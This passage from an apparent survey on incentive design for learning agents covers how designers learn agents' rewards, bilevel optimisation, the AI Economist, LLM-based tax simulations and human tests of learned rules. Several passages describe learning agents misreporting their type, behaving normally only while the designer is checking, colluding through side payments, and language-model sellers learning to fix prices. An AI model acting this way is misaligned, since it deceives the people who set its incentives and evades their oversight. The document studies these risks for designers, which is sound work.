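The adaptive strategy avoids most of the unnecessary cost when agents learn fast, but fails about one time in eight when they learn slowly. A designer that cares much more about reaching the target than about cost would do better to assume the agents learn slowly.

### Learning what the agents want

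So far the designer has known the agents' rewards. If it doesn't know them and cannot pay the agents, a learner may be able to keep it from finding them out. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) consider a designer that influences a single learner only through its own moves. The designer wants to earn as much as it would by committing to its best mixed strategy, as the leader that earned 3.5 in the first section did. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's rewards. Whatever the designer does, there is a no-regret learner that keeps it below that target by a fixed amount per round in one of them. The designer can reach the target if it knows more about the learning rule, for instance that a learner with two actions always adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its reward.

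Payments remove this obstacle, but the designer cannot rely on simply raising the payment for an action until the agent starts choosing it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, point out that no-regret learners also respond to old payments. An agent can even build up negative regret by doing better than any single action would have. If its regret is $-1{,}000$ for every action, it can behave in any way for roughly the next thousand rounds and still satisfy the no-regret assumption.

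The proposed solution for a single agent is to let the designer play against it. After each round, the designer lowers the payments for the actions the agent favours and raises the others, keeping the average payment across actions at 1. The agent tries to earn as much as possible, while the designer tries to hold its earnings down. They reach a balance only when the payments offset the agent's preferences. If one action is worth 0.8 to the agent and the other 0.4, their payments, averaged over the rounds, approach 0.8 and 1.2, so that each action is worth 1.6 in total. The designer can then infer the difference of 0.4 from the payments. It cannot learn the absolute values, but these do not affect the agent's choices. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

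With several agents, the designer studies one at a time and pays the others to keep their actions fixed. It also sends each agent a signal indicating its role. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume that agents have low regret for each signal separately, so an agent cannot use negative regret from an earlier role to delay the designer's learning.

Once it has estimated the rewards, the designer computes the best combination of recommendations and payments and steers the agents towards it, adding a margin for errors in the estimates. The designer maximises its reward minus what it pays, so payments need not shrink to zero here. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, it would keep paying one agent 1 per round to cooperate. The designer's average shortfall from the best combination shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. Against some no-regret agents, even a designer that knew every reward from the start could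 not do better than that combination in the long run.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to multi-stage games in which the designer sees only the path of play. The designer again tests different payments, but gives each test a new label. The paper assumes that an agent starts learning afresh whenever it sees a new label. Suppose the designer wants to know how much worse an action is than the agent's best one, and knows only that the difference is between 0 and 1. It tests payments of 0.25 and 0.75 for that action, each for 256 rounds. If the true difference is 0.4 and the agent's regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, the agent takes the higher offer at least 80% of the time. The designer can then rule out any difference above about 0.83. The designer tests two payments because the lower one may be too close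 to the true difference to give a clear answer.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open whether a designer that sees only the path of play can find the best equilibrium and steer agents to it at the same time. Yorulmaz and Başar show that it can, by combining these tests with steering. The distance from equilibrium behaviour and the designer's shortfall both shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, and average payments shrink as $T^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors. But the designer has to run tests for every combination of the agents' complete plans. Two agents with ten decision points each and two actions at each point have about a million combinations, which could require 42 million separate searches. The assumption about labels is also demanding, because an agent that recognises the same game under a new label has no reason to forget what it has learned.

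### Agents that learn how the designer responds

Regret compares what an agent earned with what another strategy would have earned from the payments the designer actually offered. It does not account for how different behaviour might have changed those offers. A no-regret learner therefore has no reason to manipulate the designer, but a farsighted agent does.

Suppose the designer wants an action that costs the agent 0.2 per round, and spends the first 30,000 of a million rounds learning that cost. An agent that behaves as if the action cost 0.6, in effect misreporting its type, gives up at most 0.4 per round during that time, or 12,000 in total. The designer then pays it 0.6 instead of 0.2 in each of the remaining 970,000 rounds, so the agent gains 388,000. Its average regret over all million rounds is at most 0.012, so it could easily be mistaken for a slow learner.

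Large promises also give agents a reason to collude. In the three-hunter game, the designer's payments eventually reach 144 for each hunter that keeps to the target when another departs from it. If one hunter always chooses hare and the other two always choose stag, those two each collect 144 in half of the rounds. The first hunter loses less than 1 per round by departing, so the others can easily pay it more than it loses. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies side payments like these, which people use to manipulate other people's learning agents. The paper calls a game stable if nobody has a reason to make such payments. The colluding agents can all be no-regret learners, because their regret takes the side payments into account.

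Huang and colleagues tested a designer against one simple form of exploitation. Ten agents could each choose between two actions, and the designer benefited only if all ten chose the first. Some agents were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when payments rose above a threshold, which kept the payments coming for longer. Each agent could have either of two thresholds or none, so there were $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible groups. An avaricious agent behaves like any other until the designer offers more than its threshold, so the designer has to risk some high payments to identify the avaricious agents.

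A designer that chose its early payments to identify the agents did so almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. It then came close to the results of a designer that had known the agents' types from the start. However, the agents' greed followed a fixed formula on the designer's list. An agent that studied the designer could behave normally for the first 30 steps and slow down afterwards, when the designer was no longer checking.

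## Testing a design when the agents' aims are uncertain

A designer whose calculations are all correct can still fail if it is wrong about what the agents want or how far ahead they look. It can discover many of these mistakes with little effort by first trying the design on simulated agents. Simulation can also help it find a design when the system is too complicated for exact methods.

### One search inside another

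The designer picks a candidate design, such as a set of tolls. Simulated agents learn to respond to it, usually by reinforcement learning, until their behaviour settles. The designer scores the outcome by its own reward, adjusts the design and repeats. This is called bilevel optimisation, with the agents' learning as the inner loop and the designer's search as the outer loop. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for one designer and several agents that each solve their own planning problem.

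In the outer loop, the designer would like to know which small change to the design would raise its reward, but that information can be misleading. In the earlier hidden-action example, the agent works only if the designer pays at least 1 for a good outcome. At a payment of 0.8, the agent does nothing, and the designer earns 0.076 from occasional lucky successes. Raising the payment to 0.9 lowers this to 0.066, because the agent still does nothing and each success costs more. A designer that started at 0.8 and made only small improvements would cut the payment to zero and never find out that a payment of 1 earns it 0.5.

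If a design for several agents has more than one equilibrium, the designer cannot say how "the" equilibrium responds to a small change.

### Early experiments

Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, use Bayesian optimisation, which doesn't need gradients. It estimates the designer's reward from the designs already tried and next tests the design with the highest expected improvement. In one experiment, a planner set tolls on a simplified part of London's road network with 8 junctions and 13 roads. Each agent wanted to reduce its own travel costs, and the planner wanted traffic to spread evenly over certain roads. Within 150 rounds of the outer loop, the planner found tolls on three roads that made the agents much better off in total than they were without tolls.

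In another experiment, 2,000 simulated agents chose where to position themselves, much as freelance taxi drivers do. They preferred desirable places but disliked crowds. The planner's incentives brought the agents' distribution very close to the planner's target.

This method works only if the inner loop settles. Mguni and colleagues therefore study potential games, where a single function rises whenever an agent improves its own reward, so a series of improvements cannot cycle. They state that a potential game remains one whatever incentives the designer adds. This is true if all agents receive the same payment, but not in general. For example, if the designer pays two agents by the rules of rock-paper-scissors and they have no other rewards, one of them can always gain by changing its move.

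Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, calculate the gradient instead. Let $\theta$ be the incentives, $\phi^*(\theta)$ the agents' equilibrium strategies, and $f$ the designer's loss. The effect of a small change in the incentives is

$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \phi}.$$

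The difficult part is $d\phi^*/d\theta$, the change in the equilibrium. Let $u(\theta, \phi)$ list how much each agent would gain from a small change in its own strategy. At the equilibrium, $u$ is zero. It has to stay zero when the incentives change, so

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial \phi}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}.$$

The designer can therefore calculate the gradient from the equilibrium alone, without retracing how the agents learned to play it. The formula requires a single equilibrium that changes smoothly. Wang and colleagues obtain one by giving the agents a small bonus for randomising.

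A bonus like this would also help in the hidden-action example. Suppose it makes the agent work 17% of the time at a payment of 0.8 and 31% of the time at 0.9. Raising the payment from 0.8 to 0.9 then increases the designer's reward from 0.18 to 0.23, so a designer making small improvements would move in the right direction. But the best payment for this randomising agent is about 1.1, which is more than an agent without the bonus would need.

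Wang and colleagues tested their method on two small grid games in which one player wins what the other loses. The designer adjusted two bonuses to make the players explore more of the grid. The method needed about 5 rounds of the outer loop, compared with 12 for Bayesian optimisation and 100 for a search over a fixed grid of bonuses. Each of its rounds took slightly longer, but it finished in about 18 hours, compared with about 36 for Bayesian optimisation and 300 for the grid search. The convergence proof doesn't cover the faster learning method that the agents used in these experiments.

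An older approach doesn't wait for an equilibrium at all. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, assume that each agent adjusts its strategy $\theta_i$ by a small step in the direction that raises its reward, payments included:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\left(V_i + V^p_i\right),$$

where $V_i$ is the agent's own expected reward, $V^p_i$ is its expected payment from the planner, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The planner chooses payments to maximise the agents' total reward after that step. This is a meta-gradient, meaning a gradient taken through another party's learning.

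Two agents played each of three games 4,000 times, starting with a 25% chance of cooperating. The planner could pay or fine each of them up to 3 per game. The table gives the final probability that both cooperated.

| | No planner | With the planner | After another 4,000 games without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

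Cooperation continued without the planner only in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium even without payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, the planner switched to fining defection, which was cheaper because it rarely had to collect the fines.

These results assume that the planner can calculate the agents' expected rewards exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 61%, and the planner's average payments and fines were about four times as large.

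### Planners that learn alongside the agents

The planner can also be a reinforcement learner, trained in the same simulation as the agents. This makes training unstable, because each side's problem changes whenever the other side learns. To deal with this, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) train the agents on random taxes first in *The AI Economist*, and only then let the planner optimise.

"The AI Economist" tests a planner that sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The first test uses a one-step economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax rates. The planner arrived at nearly the same rates. The second test uses a simulated world in which agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses over ten tax years. No exact solution is known for this world, so the paper compares the planner with Saez's formula.

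| | Improvement with 4 agents | Improvement with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility, weighted towards low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard regression would have put this at about 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues made the comparison fair to the formula by using the value that worked best in the simulation, about 3. They attribute much of the difference to effects the formula ignores. For example, a higher tax on top earners made them buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the agents who gathered them.

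The agents also learned to avoid tax. The planner's schedule had its highest rates in the middle, so high earners could pay less by bunching their income in some years. Suppose the rate is zero up to 40, 50% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that. An agent that earns 150 in each of two years pays 110 in total. If it earns 30 in one year and 270 in the other, it pays 71. The planner's taxes did better than the formula despite this, because the agents were already avoiding tax while the planner was learning.

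Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on how one measures welfare, and could change if taxpayers responded in ways the simulation leaves out, such as emigrating or hiding income.

More recent work replaces the reinforcement learners with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with skills and backgrounds based on US census data. A language model played each worker and chose how many hours to work, while another acted as the planner and set the taxes. All were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. The planner's tax schedule raised the welfare score by 93% compared with actual US federal tax rates.

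Karten and colleagues then tried changes to the planner's tax schedule and found one that scored 114% above the US rates, so the planner had not found the best design. The planner also did worse when it changed taxes before the workers had finished adapting. With 8 steps between changes, it reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps.

The 93% is hard to interpret. A worker in this simulation loses utility if the language model playing it judges that it is dissatisfied with its taxes. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a modest mismatch between the tax rates and a worker's views halves that worker's utility. Satisfying a dissatisfied worker could therefore double its utility without changing its income or hours.

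Simulations with language models may also depend heavily on details unrelated to the design under test. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and their payoffs the same and changed only the trading rules, which changed the outcomes about as much as switching between very different families of models. A mechanism with good theoretical properties may therefore lose them when language models make the choices. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) investigates whether this happens with mechanisms that match participants with one another.

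### Rules tested on people

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested a learned rule on human players in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In their game, one player receives 10 coins per round and three others receive between 2 and 10 each. Players decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people played under the learned rule and an alternative, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

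| Alternative to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everybody | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players that maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees trained and paid to win votes | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembled the third alternative, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When endowments were most unequal, it did no better than that alternative.

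The fourth comparison is the most useful for a designer that is unsure how its agents behave. The rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everybody was worse off. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular, so a designer that tested only that case would not have noticed the problem.

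*Deep mechanism design* describes another way the learned rule allowed for how people actually behave. With equal endowments, fully informed rational players would contribute everything if each got back their own contribution with interest. The learned rule rewarded contributions more than that, presumably because people had to discover the rule by playing and learned faster with a stronger incentive.

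*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the common fund carried over from round to round. The planner was given 200 units in this fund to allocate among four players. Each player kept some of its allocation and returned the rest, which grew by 40% before it was added to the fund. The planner's objective was to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds.

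Allocating equal amounts encouraged players to return nothing, and the pool usually ran out. Allocating in proportion to what each player had just returned permanently excluded anyone who once returned nothing. The learned rule excluded such players for only a few rounds and then made them a generous offer. Under the learned rule, players kept about 150% more in total than under the best simpler rule, and shared it more equally than under the proportional rule. These results closely matched the predictions made with the imitation players.

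The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied the main features of the learned one. If the pool contains $R$ units and player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the last round, the player's allocation is

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

With 180 units in the pool, $w$ is 0.10, so the allocation is almost proportional. With 194 units, the allocation is about halfway to equal shares. A retrained version of the learned rule produced a higher total than this simple rule, but people clearly preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. However, they had received a full explanation of the simple rule and only a vague statement of the learned rule's goal, which may account for some of their preference.

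Both studies used short online games with small stakes, and the participants came from the UK and the US. The studies are good evidence that imitation players can predict how people will respond to a new rule in the same game. They are much weaker evidence for predictions about a toll or a tax, because people have years to find ways around those.

### Checks on a finished design

A reviewer can start by keeping the design and all but one agent fixed, and training the remaining agent to earn as much as it can. If it earns clearly more than it would by obeying, the design is not incentive compatible, even if it scored well. Ivanov and colleagues' payments in the small Coin Game failed this check. Training can miss a weakness in a design that passes, so the reviewer should try several learning methods and start some runs just after an agent has disobeyed, to expose any empty threats.

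Next, the reviewer should change the assumptions about what the agents want. If the designer's reward drops suddenly within the range of aims the designer considers plausible, the design has too little margin. In the hidden-action example, the payment of 1 would fail if work cost the agent slightly more than 0.8. Raising the payment to 1.1 would reduce the designer's reward from 0.5 to 0.41, but the agent would still work at any cost up to 0.88.

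The reviewer should also vary how far ahead the agents look. The recommendations for the ten-step channel, for example, would fail with myopic senders. If the agents stop obeying recommendations when the reviewer shortens their horizon, the design depends on foresight that the real agents may not have.

The reviewer should look for other equilibria by repeating the simulation from many starting behaviours, including bad ones, and report the worst result as well as the average. In Baumann and colleagues' stag hunt, average mutual cooperation was 69%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, when the planner's payments and fines had to cancel out. Ten runs would give about these figures if seven reached almost full cooperation and three reached none. The design therefore probably either worked or failed completely in each run, which a reader could not tell from the average alone.

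The agents may also find an equilibrium that benefits them and harms the designer. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models acting as sellers came to set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as simpler learning programs had done before. A short simulation can miss this if the agents need time to learn to cooperate.

The gap to the direct-control benchmark shows the most that a better design could gain. If the designer would earn 50 with no design, 90 with the proposed one and 100 under direct control, the design has achieved 80% of the possible improvement. A percentage gain over a weak baseline doesn't show how much of the possible improvement has been achieved. If a design appears to beat direct control, the reviewer has probably left out some payments or failed to find the best actions for the benchmark, unless the agents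 know something that the benchmark ignores. A large gap may be unavoidable because the agents choose their own actions, or the search for a design may have stopped too early. Trying small changes to the design, as Karten and colleagues did, can show that the search stopped too early.

Finally, the stated reward may not measure what the designer wants. The planner in the London experiment scored its tolls by how evenly traffic spread over a chosen set of roads. Three roads carrying 10 cars each get a perfect score, but so do three roads carrying 2 each while the other 24 cars are stuck on a road outside the set. The reviewer should therefore also judge the design by measures that were not used in the search. The reviewer should also ask the people affected which design they prefer, since players in the common-pool game preferred a rule other than the highest-scoring one.
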